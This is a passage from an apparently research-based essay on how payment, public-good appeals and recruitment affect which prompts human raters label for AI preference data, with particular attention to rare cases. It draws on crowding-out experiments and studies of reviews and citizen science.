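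Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has a similar system called Showdown. Contributors get free use of leading models for work and personal life, and the chat application occasionally shows them two answers to compare. They can skip a comparison or opt out of voting. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* that legal professionals wrote 3.7% of all prompts about law and policy, but 16.6% of those about pleadings, motions and briefs. The mix of prompts in such a system depends heavily on who uses it.

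Companies usually keep this kind of feedback to themselves. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) proposes a way for users to share it publicly. A browser extension records a user's chats on supported websites and lets the user rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It keeps the chats on the user's computer for 24 hours so the user can delete any they consider private. It then uploads the rest to a server that tries to remove names and other personal details, and the researchers publish the result.

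The researchers expect people to contribute without pay for the benefit of the community, because open research lags behind companies that collect data from their own customers. To encourage this, they designed the extension to record chats without extra clicks and let users own their data and ask for its removal. They also plan to recognize contributors, for example by showing how many conversations they have shared.

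There is little evidence that such an appeal works. Ten people tried the extension and liked it, and half of them used its menu to rate or delete chats. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the extension doesn't yet have many users. Their collection holds more than 2.3 million conversations, but over a million of them come from a single older dataset.

Even a successful appeal of this kind might do little for rare cases. People decide once whether to install the extension, which then records whatever they do. Their most frequent choice after that is which chats to delete. They are probably most likely to delete chats about illness, legal trouble or family conflict, so these may make up a smaller share of the published data than of users' real conversations.

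### Careful users and careless ones

A company that relies on users' own prompts can't check them with test questions, because it doesn't know the right answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better overall. Someone who reads the answers should prefer the better model more often than someone who clicks at random. In their model, a user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

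1/2 + η·(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a careful person would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. With μ = 0.74, a careful user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50 and a random clicker about 25 times. A program estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then works out each user's likely η from their record. The company drops the labels of the least attentive.

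The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model in place of the careful reader. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised the win rate of the language model trained on the labels against its untrained version by one to six percentage points in four tests, for instance from 63% to 67%. Dropping users didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then look alike.

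That last result suggests that the method could discard careful users' labels on rare cases. As tested, it assumes that the stronger model has the same advantage with every user. Cai and Li note that a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 both pick the stronger model 60% of the time, so the method can't tell them apart from their votes alone. If the "stronger" model is no better than the other in Bodo, a careful Bodo speaker will pick each model half the time, and the program will take them for a random clicker and throw away all their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, which could solve the problem if there are enough users of each rare kind to form a group. They also mention rewarding attentive users with points or badges, which the Bodo speaker would not receive without one of these corrections.

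### Choosing the items directly

Active selection means using a program to choose which items raters label, instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a project has 100,000 prompts, of which 2,000 are rare, and can afford 5,000 labels. With a random draw, about 100 of those labels, or 2%, go to rare prompts. The imperfect program from the bonus example flags 90% of rare items and 5% of the others, so here it would flag 1,800 rare prompts and 4,900 common ones. If the project spends half its labels on flagged prompts and half on the rest, about 677 labels, or 13.5%, go to rare prompts.

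To reach that share from a random queue, raters would have to skip 87% of the common prompts they saw. No experiment on motives has found an effect close to that size. Active selection also needs no bonus, though rare prompts may take longer and cost more in wages. The project does have to record how it selected prompts. To estimate how good a model is for the average user, it should count each label on an unflagged prompt about 14 times as heavily as one on a flagged prompt, because unflagged prompts were 14 times less likely to be selected.

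Research on active selection mostly aims to make each label more useful, not to get more rare prompts labeled. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) looks for the pairs of answers that teach a reward model the most, so that it needs fewer labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does this within each prompt and leaves the choice of prompts to future work. Picking better pairs doesn't change how many labels go to rare prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) adds that a project can choose the rater along with the comparison, which would let it send the cardiology question to a cardiologist.

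The case for item assignment is weaker when the pool lacks a kind of case entirely, because no selection rule can assign raters a prompt that isn't there. If one prompt in 100,000 concerns a particular drug interaction, a pool of 100,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. A project can pay specialists to write the missing prompts, but only for gaps it knows about. For the others, as with the rarity bonus, it depends on what writers contribute without being asked, and no known experiment has compared how many new kinds of prompt paid and unpaid writers contribute.

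### Knowing that a prompt is rare

Even raters who can choose their items may be unable to favour rare ones. Biome's users learn which species are rare from its suggestions and points, but raters get no such information about prompts. A rater who has judged 50 prompts, one of them about beekeeping, can't tell whether beekeeping prompts make up 0.1% or 10% of the pool.

Employers often tell raters very little about their projects. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows a woman it calls Katya, who wrote example questions and ideal answers for Mercor. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for. Later she assessed chats between a bot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She could guess something about those users from their chats, but she could hardly have guessed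 what was missing from the client's data.

Raters have some knowledge of which prompts are rare. A Bodo speaker knows that few people write to chatbots in Bodo, and a nurse knows that most people don't ask about ventilator settings. But people judge rarity by their own experience, so a tax lawyer may find an obscure tax question ordinary, while a rater who knows no tax law may think all such questions are rare. Active selection makes rarity harder to judge because it shows raters a larger share of rare prompts. In the example above, these make up 2% of the pool but 13.5% of what raters see, so a rater who tried to help by concentrating on whatever seemed scarce could easily pick the wrong items.

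A project could mark a prompt as one of a kind that few people have judged. But it would first have to identify the prompt as rare, and then it could usually just assign it to a rater. The mark is more useful where the project has little control over who labels what, such as on a volunteer site, where it might persuade someone to stay for one more difficult item, or on a page that lists the subjects for which the project still needs prompts.

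## Does payment weaken the wish to contribute?

A volunteer site that wants more labels could start paying for them. If payment doesn't weaken the volunteers' wish to help, the site gains labels and keeps whatever attention its volunteers gave to rare cases. If it does, the toy model implies that the labeling of rare cases suffers most. The larger this effect, the stronger the case for public-good framing over well-aimed payment.

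### Why payment might backfire

People may draw conclusions about a job from being offered money to do it. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, connect this idea with a 2003 paper by Bénabou and Tirole. The employer knows things about the task that the worker doesn't, so the worker may take the offer as a sign that the task is dull, that it does little good, or that nobody expects people to work hard at it without pay. A rater can find out whether labeling is dull by trying it for ten minutes, but it's much harder to find out how much good a label does, so a wrong guess about that could last.

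Payment can also cast doubt on a contributor's motives, according to Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 theory. This doubt matters most when other people are watching, so it matters less to a rater working alone at home, who has only their self-image to protect.

Payment may also turn a favor into a trade. Someone who would gladly translate a letter for a neighbor might refuse to do it for 50 cents. On this account, any mention of money weakens the wish to help, and only a large enough sum makes up for it.

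The toy model shows how this could affect rare cases. The rater with a = 0.9 labels only rare items when unpaid. Suppose any mention of money lowers a to 0.5, and the pool again has 980 easy items and 20 rare ones. At 0.5 per label, the rater labels nothing. At 2.5, they label all the easy items and none of the rare ones, and they label rare items again only when the rate exceeds 3. If a project went from no pay to 2.5 per label, its total would rise from 20 labels to 980, but it would lose every label on a rare case. The people running the project might not notice, and an experiment that measured only total effort would not detect the loss.

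### A tenth of a shekel

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) report two experiments from Israel in *Pay Enough*. In the first, 160 students at the University of Haifa received 60 shekels each to take a 50-question quiz drawn from a university entrance test. A quarter got nothing more, and the others also got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each right answer. In the second, 90 pairs of high-school students went door to door collecting for charity. The researchers told every pair why the collection mattered and that the results would be public, and promised some pairs a payment equal to 1% or 10% of what they collected.

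| | Average | Got no answers right, or collected nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz, no extra pay | 28.4 right answers | 4 of 40 |
| Quiz, 0.1 shekels per right answer | 23.1 right answers | 8 of 40 |
| Quiz, 1 shekel per right answer | 34.7 right answers | 0 of 40 |
| Quiz, 3 shekels per right answer | 34.1 right answers | 0 of 40 |
| Collection, no pay | 239 shekels | 3 of 30 pairs |
| Collection, 1% | 154 shekels | 9 of 30 pairs |
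| Collection, 10% | 219 shekels | 2 of 30 pairs |

In both experiments, people did worse with the smallest payment than with none, and in the collection even those paid 10% did no better than those paid nothing. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. If the smallest payment had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least as large between the unpaid and lowest-paid groups about one time in 11 for the quiz and one time in 10 for the collection.

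Much of the difference came from people who hardly tried. Among students with at least 16 right answers, the average was 33.1 without extra pay and 30.7 with 0.1 shekels, a gap that could easily be chance. If raters reacted in this way, a project with an assigned queue would lose some raters by offering a token payment, but the rare share of its labels wouldn't change. Giving up doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the ten most successful unpaid pairs collected 439 shekels on average, while the ten most successful pairs paid 1% collected 316.

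Few people expected this. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for each question a quiz-taker answered correctly, and asked whether they wanted to give the quiz-taker a tenth of it. Forty-six did, and got a worse result than if they had paid nothing.

Later tests support the charity result better than the quiz result. When Dessi and Rustichini (2011) offered people one euro, one cent or nothing per right answer, every group got about 18 or 19 of 27 questions right. DellaVigna and Pope's workers pressed more keys for a cent per 1,000 points than for no pay. But *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) repeated the collection experiment with 245 pairs of students, and pairs paid 1% again collected less than unpaid pairs. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*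 (Chao, 2017) studied the same problem among donors, and Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated it in 2024.

Volunteers who label for a shared resource are more like the students collecting donations door to door than people taking a quiz, because they too start out wanting to help others. A token payment therefore risks weakening their wish to contribute.

Payment may also discourage the keenest volunteers most. In a donation game studied by Lancker et al. (2025), private incentives lowered giving even beyond the range where they applied, and the effect was strongest among the more generous donors. If a few devoted people supply most of the rare labels, as one user may have done on Biome, a project could lose many of those labels while its total number of labels hardly changed.

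### Blood and plasma

Most field evidence on blood donation suggests that rewards increase giving, although people who worry about crowding out often cite blood donation as an example. In an experiment with nearly 100,000 people, described in *Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011), those offered a reward were more likely to give blood, and larger rewards had larger effects. Macis later summarized the field studies of blood donation, including his own with Lacetera and Slonim, for a World Bank blog. Of the 19 rewards in those studies, 18 increased donations, including T-shirts, $5 gift cards and a paid day off work. The exception was a free cholesterol test.

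That count leaves out the size of the effects, and not everyone interprets the evidence the same way. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, pooled experiments on financial and other incentives. According to *A fair exchange*, an article on paying kidney donors, they found that incentives had no effect on the likelihood of donating, though the evidence was limited. Even that result does not support the fear that rewards drive donors away.

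Macis suggests why blood donors might respond better to rewards than people in laboratories. The donors didn't know they were in a study, and they may have taken the reward as a token of thanks because nobody called it payment. They usually got it for turning up, whether or not they gave blood. Payment per label puts a price on each unit of work, so the blood studies are better evidence about something like a gift card for an afternoon of labeling. In the large experiment, though, people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received none.

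The closest thing to a rarity bonus in this field comes from Belgium, where the Red Cross in Flanders thanks donors with coupons worth €1.50, one for blood and two for plasma. *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards* (Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert, 2025) tested a third coupon for plasma. It raised plasma donations by 7.1% a month, on top of a 4.6% gain from telling donors about the existing coupons, but blood donations at the same centers fell by 3.3%. A very small bonus for one kind of donation can therefore draw people away from another, though the two percentages have different bases and don't show whether donations rose overall. Such a shift might help a labeling project that already has plenty of common labels.

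In a survey, Bruers and colleagues found two plausible motives for the response. Donors may have wanted to return the favor, and they may have taken the extra coupon as a sign that the need for plasma had grown. This reading of the coupon is the reverse of the bad signal in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 argument. In the toy model, if raters read a bonus this way, it would raise b for rare items as well as p.

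Offering payment can also make people suspect that something is risky or unpleasant. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports a survey of 513 vaccine-hesitant adults about COVID-19 vaccination. Prompting them to think about a payment lowered their belief in the vaccine's safety by 9 percentage points, and one in seven were willing to have the vaccine without an incentive but declined when asked to consider one. These results are survey answers, and Macis points out that surveys about blood rewards had predicted donors' behavior badly. Still, a rater who sees double pay for medical prompts could conclude either that the project is short of such prompts or that the prompts are upsetting to read. The project could explain the higher rate in a sentence at no extra cost.

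### Pooled results, and what happens when the money stops

In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) pooled 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrected them for researchers' and journals' tendency to favor positive results. In field experiments, the corrected effect of pay on performance was close to zero. In laboratory experiments, the partial correlation was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14, so pay accounted for about half a percent of the variation in performance that other factors didn't explain. Pay had an even smaller effect on prosocial behavior than on games and work.

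If payment has almost no effect on how much people contribute, the money may motivate them little, or it may motivate them a lot but weaken their wish to contribute by about as much. One way to tell these apart is to stop paying and see whether people then contribute less than they would have if they had never been paid.

Huffman and Bognanno studied 39 people who were paid $18 an hour to promote a mobile payment service at a street festival. For one hour, 20 of them also earned $5 for every customer they signed up. They signed up more customers than the others during that hour, but by the end of the day they were signing up fewer. The researchers found little evidence that tiredness was the cause. In a follow-up survey, some workers reported lower motivation, though a minority reported higher motivation. The two groups worked on different blocks of the street, and with so few people, one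 or two workers having a bad afternoon would affect the results.

Studies with larger samples find less damage. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which 2,894 users of natural resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation on average, and people didn't conserve less after the payments ended. Posting on Biome didn't drop after the trial either. Lacetera and colleagues saw fewer donations just after their rewards ended, but they attribute this to donors changing when they visited.

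Small samples are a general weakness of this research. Cala and colleagues cite Esteves-Sorenson and Broce's survey of 82 papers on related questions, in which the median experiment had 15 people per condition. The same two researchers paid students to taste and evaluate cookies, a task they were willing to do for free. In an MIT Press Reader interview, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Esteves-Sorenson says the test mirrored the classic experiment on crowding out and found no evidence that pay did harm.

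All these studies measure how much people do. For rare cases, the kind of work they do matters more, and pay and motivation may affect it differently. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, found that incentives were the better predictor of quantity, while interest in the task was the better predictor of quality. This doesn't show that changing the incentive would change the work, so an experiment has to vary the pay and the purpose separately.

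### Ten cents a word

*Paying for what kind of performance?* (Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2018) reports such an experiment with 122 students at the University of South Carolina. Students had eight minutes to spell words. They spelled each word from some or all of seven letters on a screen, then got seven new letters. As in Scrabble, rare letters were worth more points. A student could therefore spell many short, low-scoring words or fewer high-scoring ones, much as a rater who can choose items can label many easy prompts or fewer hard ones.

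The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four groups. Two groups got a flat $7, and two got 10 cents per word. In one group of each kind, students also earned 2 cents a point for a local charity of their choice, but only for words worth at least 5 points. The researchers told all four groups that they hoped to learn how many points people could accumulate.

The number of valuable words in the table is the average number of words multiplied by the average share worth at least 5 points. This number does not appear in the paper.

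| | Words | Points per word | Share worth 5 points or more | Valuable words (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7, no charity | 33.8 | 6.69 | 87% | 29 |
| $7, charity | 31.2 | 6.94 | 89% | 28 |
| 10 cents a word, no charity | 59.3 | 5.65 | 69% | 41 |
| 10 cents a word, charity | 38.7 | 6.54 | 85% | 33 |

Without a charity, payment per word raised the number of words students spelled by 76% and lowered the average value of a word by about a point, as critics of such pay expect. With a charity, it raised the number of words by only 24% and lowered their average value by 0.4 points.

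Payment does not seem to have weakened the wish to help in this experiment. If it had, the charity should have mattered less to students paid by the word than to those on a flat fee. Instead, it raised the value of a word by 0.89 points under payment per word and by 0.25 points under flat pay, which could be chance. But students on flat pay had little room to improve, since nearly nine in ten of their words were already valuable.

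The last column matters most to someone who wants rare labels. Students paid by the word with no charity produced the lowest share of valuable words but the highest number of them. The figure of 41 is too high if the fastest spellers also had the lowest share of valuable words, but even in the most extreme case it would be about 35, still above both flat-pay groups. The students paid by the word also cost less, at an average of $5.93 each compared with $7.

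Adding a charity to payment per word cut the number of words by 35% and the number of valuable ones by about a fifth. This is odd, because if these students had spelled as many words as the group without a charity, they would have earned more for themselves and, by the same kind of rough multiplication, about $5.60 instead of $4.70 for the charity. They may have aimed for a high score on each word without thinking about the total, which would fit the warm glow that DellaVigna and Pope's Red Cross results suggested. The charity group may also have had slower spellers by chance.

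Raters who are paid per label and told that their work serves the public most resemble the group with both incentives. Going by the table, they would give fewer labels than raters who work only for pay, but a larger share would be valuable. However, the students could work out a word's value to the charity from the number on each letter, and raters have no such numbers for prompts. The donation was also tied to that value, which is a much more specific incentive than being told that the work helps everyone. Finally, valuable words were plentiful, while a rare case might be one prompt in 50.

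### What thirty people per group can establish

The main finding of Jones and colleagues is that the charity dampened the effect of pay. The size of that dampening is a difference between two differences: 25.6 extra words without a charity minus 7.6 with one, or 18.0. The variances of all four averages add up, so the standard error is

√(10.25²/31 + 13.13²/29 + 19.51²/31 + 30.90²/31) ≈ 7.2

where each fraction is a group's standard deviation, squared and divided by the number of students in it. The 95% interval runs from about 4 words to 32. At the low end, the charity hardly interferes with the pay. At the high end, payment per word reduces the number of words when there is a charity. The same calculation for points per word gives a dampening of 0.64, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.2.

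An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the dampening only if the dampening is about 20 words or more, nearly four fifths of the whole effect of pay. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate it. If the true dampening were 9 words, the experiment would have needed about 600 students, roughly five times as many, to have the same chance of detecting it. Adjusting for the students' measured ability and background reduces the estimate from 18.0 to 13.9 words.

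Afterwards, the students worked for another eight minutes and could keep their own scheme or switch to a flat $9 with no charity. In the group with $7 and a charity, 19 of 31 turned down the extra $2, while only one of the 29 students with $7 and no charity kept that scheme. The charity group had been raising roughly $4 per person, so turning down the $2 made sense for anyone who valued a dollar for the charity at 50 cents or more. Students who scored higher on a survey of public service motivation were more likely to keep the charity scheme.

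The choices of students paid by the word are harder to interpret. In the group with a charity, 12 of 31 kept their scheme, compared with 11 of 31 in the group without one. In the group without a charity, those who stayed were better spellers than those who left, but they had averaged only about 70 words, worth $7, and they refused $9. Perhaps they expected to speed up or liked being paid by results. Either would also explain why people in the charity group stayed, so the charity group's choice is poor evidence that they wanted to help.

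### Who gains from the labels

The South Carolina students picked their own charity, but a rater at a commercial AI company hears about the public good from the company itself, which stands to profit, and may wonder why it brings up the subject. Huffman and Bognanno cite laboratory evidence that the effect of piece rates depends on what workers think their employer's motives are. The MovieLens members who contributed less after reading about the value of their ratings may have had a similar suspicion, even though that site was not a business.

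An appeal can work well when people believe it. In the 2024 repeat of the collection experiment, the researchers stressed the importance of the task to some unpaid pairs and promised them public recognition. These pairs collected the most, ahead of the other unpaid pairs and the pairs paid 1% or 10%. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from stressing the task's importance and how much from the promised recognition.

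The researchers also told students that they, not the charities, were funding the payments. Otherwise, a student might have felt that being paid left less money for the cause. A nonprofit labeling project that pays raters out of donations would face this problem, but a company that pays them out of revenue would not.

If a company keeps the labels to itself, its raters may decide that talk of the public good is a way to get work for less pay, and they would be partly right. This distrust would harm the labelling of rare items most, as crowding out would. A company could reduce the distrust by publishing the labels under an open licence, which raters can check, and by leaving pay unchanged when it introduces the message. No known trial has tested either step with raters of model outputs.

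Many paid raters have little wish to contribute that payment could weaken. Katya, the Mercor contractor, didn't know what her work was for, so a rarity bonus could hardly have weakened her wish to help. The risk of weakening that wish is greatest at a site like Arena, whose visitors vote without pay. Offering them a cent per vote would repeat the 1% condition of the collection experiment with millions of people.

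A project with both kinds of rater may want to advertise its pay differently to each. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports three experiments with 2,203 adults and a donation campaign among 22,468 alumni. Making a reward more prominent worked better on people with little wish to help than on people with a strong one. A job advertisement could therefore lead with the pay rate, while a message to long-standing volunteers could lead with the gaps in the data and mention the money later.

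## Do payment and public-good framing bring in different raters?

An advertisement that leads with the pay rate may also attract different people than one that leads with the gaps in the data. A pool's rare share can then change even if no one labels differently. Suppose nurses give 10% of their labels to rare cases, students give 2%, and everyone gives the same number of labels. A pool of 50 nurses and 50 students has a rare share of 6%. If a different advertisement brings in 10 nurses and 90 students, the share falls to 2.8%.

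The closest experiments on who responds to pay or an appeal concern online reviews, which are also preference judgments that people give by choice.

### Who reviews an employer

People rate their employers from one to five stars on the website Glassdoor. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues analyzed 188,623 US reviews from 2013 to 2016. Some reviewers had posted unprompted. Others had run into the site's "give to get" rule, which rewards reviewers with access to information rather than money. Under this rule, new visitors who have viewed three items must post a review to see more.

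One-star and five-star ratings made up 39% of the voluntary reviews and 33% of the rewarded ones. The average rating differed by only 0.02 stars because the extra one-star and five-star ratings in the voluntary reviews nearly cancelled out. Industry rankings still differed between the two groups. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the rewarded reviews but below it in the voluntary ones.

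Marinescu and colleagues' explanation is that people with moderate opinions have little reason to post them. Suppose writing a review takes 3 units of effort. Someone with a terrible boss gets 4 units of satisfaction from posting one, and someone whose job is all right gets 1. Without a reward, only the first person writes. A reward worth 2.5 units to both changes only the second person's decision. However, the Glassdoor data can't rule out that some visitors clicked a middling rating just to get past the page.

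The researchers also ran an experiment with 639 Mechanical Turk workers who had a main job elsewhere. Everyone earned 20 cents for a short survey. Some had to rate their main employer to get the money, while others could decline and still be paid. They also varied what they offered or said to encourage a review.

| Condition | Share who reviewed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Had to review, no encouragement | 100% | 4.02 |
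| Could decline, no encouragement | 66.7% | 3.45 |
| Could decline, 15 cents extra | 83.9% | 3.72 |
| Could decline, told that reviews help others choose jobs | 81.5% | 4.07 |

The averages come from the paper's regressions. The paper's text gives 2.30 for the second row, apparently because it counts people who declined as zero stars. When people could decline and received no encouragement, the satisfied ones tended not to leave reviews. Offering an extra 5 cents brought in no more reviews than offering no encouragement.

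Marinescu and colleagues conclude that both the 15-cent payment and the message removed the bias. The evidence is better for the message, which raised the average by 0.62 stars compared with no encouragement, about 2.6 times the standard error. The payment raised it by 0.28 stars, only 1.1 times the standard error. The 2021 journal version, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, reports that the payment and the message each also lowered the share of extreme reviews.

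But the message seems to have reached the right average through two errors that cancelled out. Among people who had to review, those who read the message gave 3.69 stars on average, 0.33 fewer than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that thinking about job seekers made people wary of being too positive. Among people who could decline, the message attracted especially satisfied reviewers, which pushed the average back up. With about 50 people in each group, both effects are significant only at the 10% level. If they are real, public-good framing can change how people judge an item as well as who judges it, so a project that adopts it may get different labels on its common cases too.

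### A $25 coupon on Airbnb

In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) studied a far larger sample. Between April 2014 and May 2016, Airbnb ran an experiment on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest hadn't written a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

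The coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37%. The last column of the table shows the ratings of the additional reviewers. It is calculated from the paper's figures and assumes that guests who would have written a review anyway gave the same rating with or without the coupon.

| Rating | Reviews after a reminder | Reviews after a coupon offer | Additional reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
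| 1 star | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 stars | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 3 stars | 5.8% | 7.7% | 11.2% |
| 4 stars | 27.7% | 30.6% | 36.1% |
| 5 stars | 62.9% | 58.0% | 48.8% |

Additional reviewers were about twice as likely as other reviewers to give three stars, and no more likely to give one star. This fits the idea that payment brings in people with moderate views. Both groups had given five stars on about 69% of their earlier trips, so the additional reviewers weren't simply harsher judges.

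The additional reviewers did seem more careful with money. By the same kind of calculation as in the table, they had spent about $540 on their stay, on average, compared with $639 for guests who reviewed after a plain reminder. A fixed payment appeals most to people who find the sum worth the trouble, so few cardiologists would label for $15 an hour.

The coupon did little to bring in reviews of the rarest experiences. About 1% of stays led to a complaint to Airbnb, and even when offered the coupon, guests who had complained were less likely to write a review than guests who hadn't. Fradkin and Holtz also found that, at a given star rating, reviews written for the coupon followed worse stays than other reviews did, so the ratings were less informative.

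People who visit Arena or see a thumbs-down button also choose whether to give a judgment. Suppose 100 people see the same two answers. Seventy mildly prefer the first and 30 strongly prefer the second. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second group vote, the second answer wins by 15 votes to 7. If a payment got everyone to vote, the first answer would win by 70 to 30.

Which result is better depends on why the 30 feel strongly. The unpaid vote is more useful if they know that the first answer is wrong, but if they merely dislike its tone, the paid vote more accurately reflects what people want.

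### Four emails about gravitational waves

Framing can also affect recruitment when no money is involved. Lee, Crowston and colleagues (2018), in *Appealing to different motivations in a message to recruit citizen scientists*, tested this on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify scientific data. In October 2016 they emailed 36,513 people on its mailing list about a new project, Gravity Spy, in which volunteers classify the noise that disturbs gravitational-wave detectors. Each person got one of four versions of the email, which differed only in their first and last sentences, and about 9,130 people received each version.

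| Appeal | Visited the site | Classified anything | Total classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about astrophysics | 529 | 194 | 38,140 |
| Contribute to science | 508 | 215 | 63,151 |
| Join fellow volunteers | 490 | 176 | 30,844 |
| Help scientists | 429 | 223 | 53,321 |

The appeal to learning drew the most visitors, and the appeal to help scientists drew the fewest. But 52% of the visitors who had received the "help scientists" email went on to classify something, compared with 36% to 42% of the others. (These shares follow from the paper's counts, which don't match the slightly higher percentages it prints.)

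That contrast partly reflects who clicked, because an email that attracts fewer curious visitors will have a higher share of contributors among its visitors. Between 1.9% and 2.4% of recipients became contributors, depending on which of the four versions they were sent. The two versions about helping science or scientists produced 438 contributors, 18% more than the 370 from the two about what the reader would get. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 60, but Lee and colleagues did not plan or test this grouping.

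The differences in total classifications are less reliable. Lee and colleagues shuffled the volunteers into 1,000 random groups and found that the "contribute to science" total was higher than 98% of the random groups' totals. But with four real groups, the chance that at least one would have a total that high by luck is about 8%. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in how much each contributor did or in how many came back for a second session.

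The researchers also point out that the experiment can't separate selection from motivation. The "contribute to science" email may have attracted people who were going to do more anyway, or it may have encouraged people to do more. Zooniverse collects no demographic information, so the researchers couldn't compare the four groups' backgrounds. Everyone on the list had already signed up to a volunteer site, and none of the emails offered money.

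Where people heard about the project mattered more than the wording. Over the same months, another 2,808 people who had received none of the emails joined and made 520,972 classifications, nearly three times as many as the four email groups together. Publicity also came up at OpenAssistant, where more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated chatbot conversations for a public dataset. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) attribute the dataset's many Spanish messages to publicity from well-known people in Spanish-language machine learning. A project that wants labels in Bodo might gain more from publicity by one popular Bodo broadcaster than from any choice between payment and framing.

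### A few people do most of the work

An incentive's effect on a pool depends mostly on whether it attracts and keeps the few people who do most of the labeling. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni studied the first 180 days of seven Zooniverse projects with 100,386 users in total. The most active 10% of users in each project made between 71% and 88% of its classifications. Across the projects, the 73% of users who came on only one day made 15% of the classifications. The top contributors did more mainly because they put in more hours, though they also worked slightly faster than the rest.

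Paid work is concentrated too. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, examined three large image-labeling jobs on Mechanical Turk. In each, the busiest fifth of workers completed about 90% of the tasks. On the largest job, the busiest 1% of workers spent the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days describing images, on average.

A single heavy contributor can therefore determine a pool's rare share. Suppose 99 raters give 10 labels each, and 2% of those labels, about 20, are on rare cases. The hundredth rater prefers obscure questions and gives 1,000 labels, 300 of them on rare cases. The rare share of all 1,990 labels is then 16%, although it is only 2% among the other 99 raters. If the hundredth rater had labeled only common cases, the pool's rare share would have been 1%.

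Statisticians can express this as an effective number of raters, which is the square of the total number of labels divided by the sum of each rater's squared number of labels:

(Σnᵢ)² / Σnᵢ²

Here nᵢ is the number of labels from rater i. In the example, the formula gives 1,990² / (99 × 10² + 1,000²), or about 3.9, so the pool's rare share is roughly as unreliable as one based on four equal contributors. If a paid pool and an unpaid pool each have one such enthusiast, the difference between their rare shares may reflect little more than those two people's tastes. The Biome user who posted 375 species may have had this kind of effect.

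Payment and framing could still attract different kinds of heavy contributors. Someone who spends 45 days describing images for pay probably needs the income, while a volunteer who does the same needs free time and a strong interest in the subject. That interest may lead the volunteer to label unusual items, or to label the same narrow topic repeatedly. When Jones and colleagues let students choose how they would earn, those with more public service motivation were more likely to keep working for charity, so some sorting by motive occurs. No known study has measured whether this sorting leads to more labels on rare cases.

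When raters are assigned items instead of choosing them, an enthusiast's tastes don't affect the share of labels that go to rare cases. In the image-description job, for example, workers received images at random. But one person's opinions can still dominate the labels.

### Rare items and rarely heard raters

A project can have plenty of labels on a common item and still lack some people's views of it. For example, thousands of raters may have compared answers to a question about whether to lend money to a brother, but hardly any of them may come from a place where refusing would be shameful. A label from such a rater doesn't raise the rare share, because the question itself is common.

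Rare prompts sometimes need rare raters, since only a Bodo speaker can judge an answer in Bodo. But an appeal to programmers might bring in many unusual coding prompts while making the raters more alike.

OpenAssistant shows how uniform a volunteer pool can be. Its contributors wrote in 35 languages, yet 89.1% of those who answered a survey identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably reflects its contributors' interests and values, especially those of the most active. The survey had only 270 responses and went out on the project's Discord server, so it may have missed less involved contributors.

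Volunteer projects don't all attract the same people. More than 80% of the volunteers in a survey by *Galaxy Zoo* (2013), a project in which the public classifies galaxies, were also male, but men aged 50 to 65 were overrepresented and men under 30 underrepresented. By contrast, 72.8% of the 305 long-term paid workers who answered Hata and colleagues' survey were women. The subject and the place of recruitment could explain this difference as much as payment could, because the paid workers all lived in the United States, described everyday photographs and found the job on a different website.

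Attracting underrepresented raters also does little good if the project discards their judgments. Suppose three raters judge each item and the project keeps the majority's choice. If 10% of raters hold a minority view, that view becomes the label on only 2.8% of items. If a recruitment drive raises their share to 30%, the figure rises to 21.6%. Keeping the individual votes would preserve the minority's view in both cases.

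### What the raters are for

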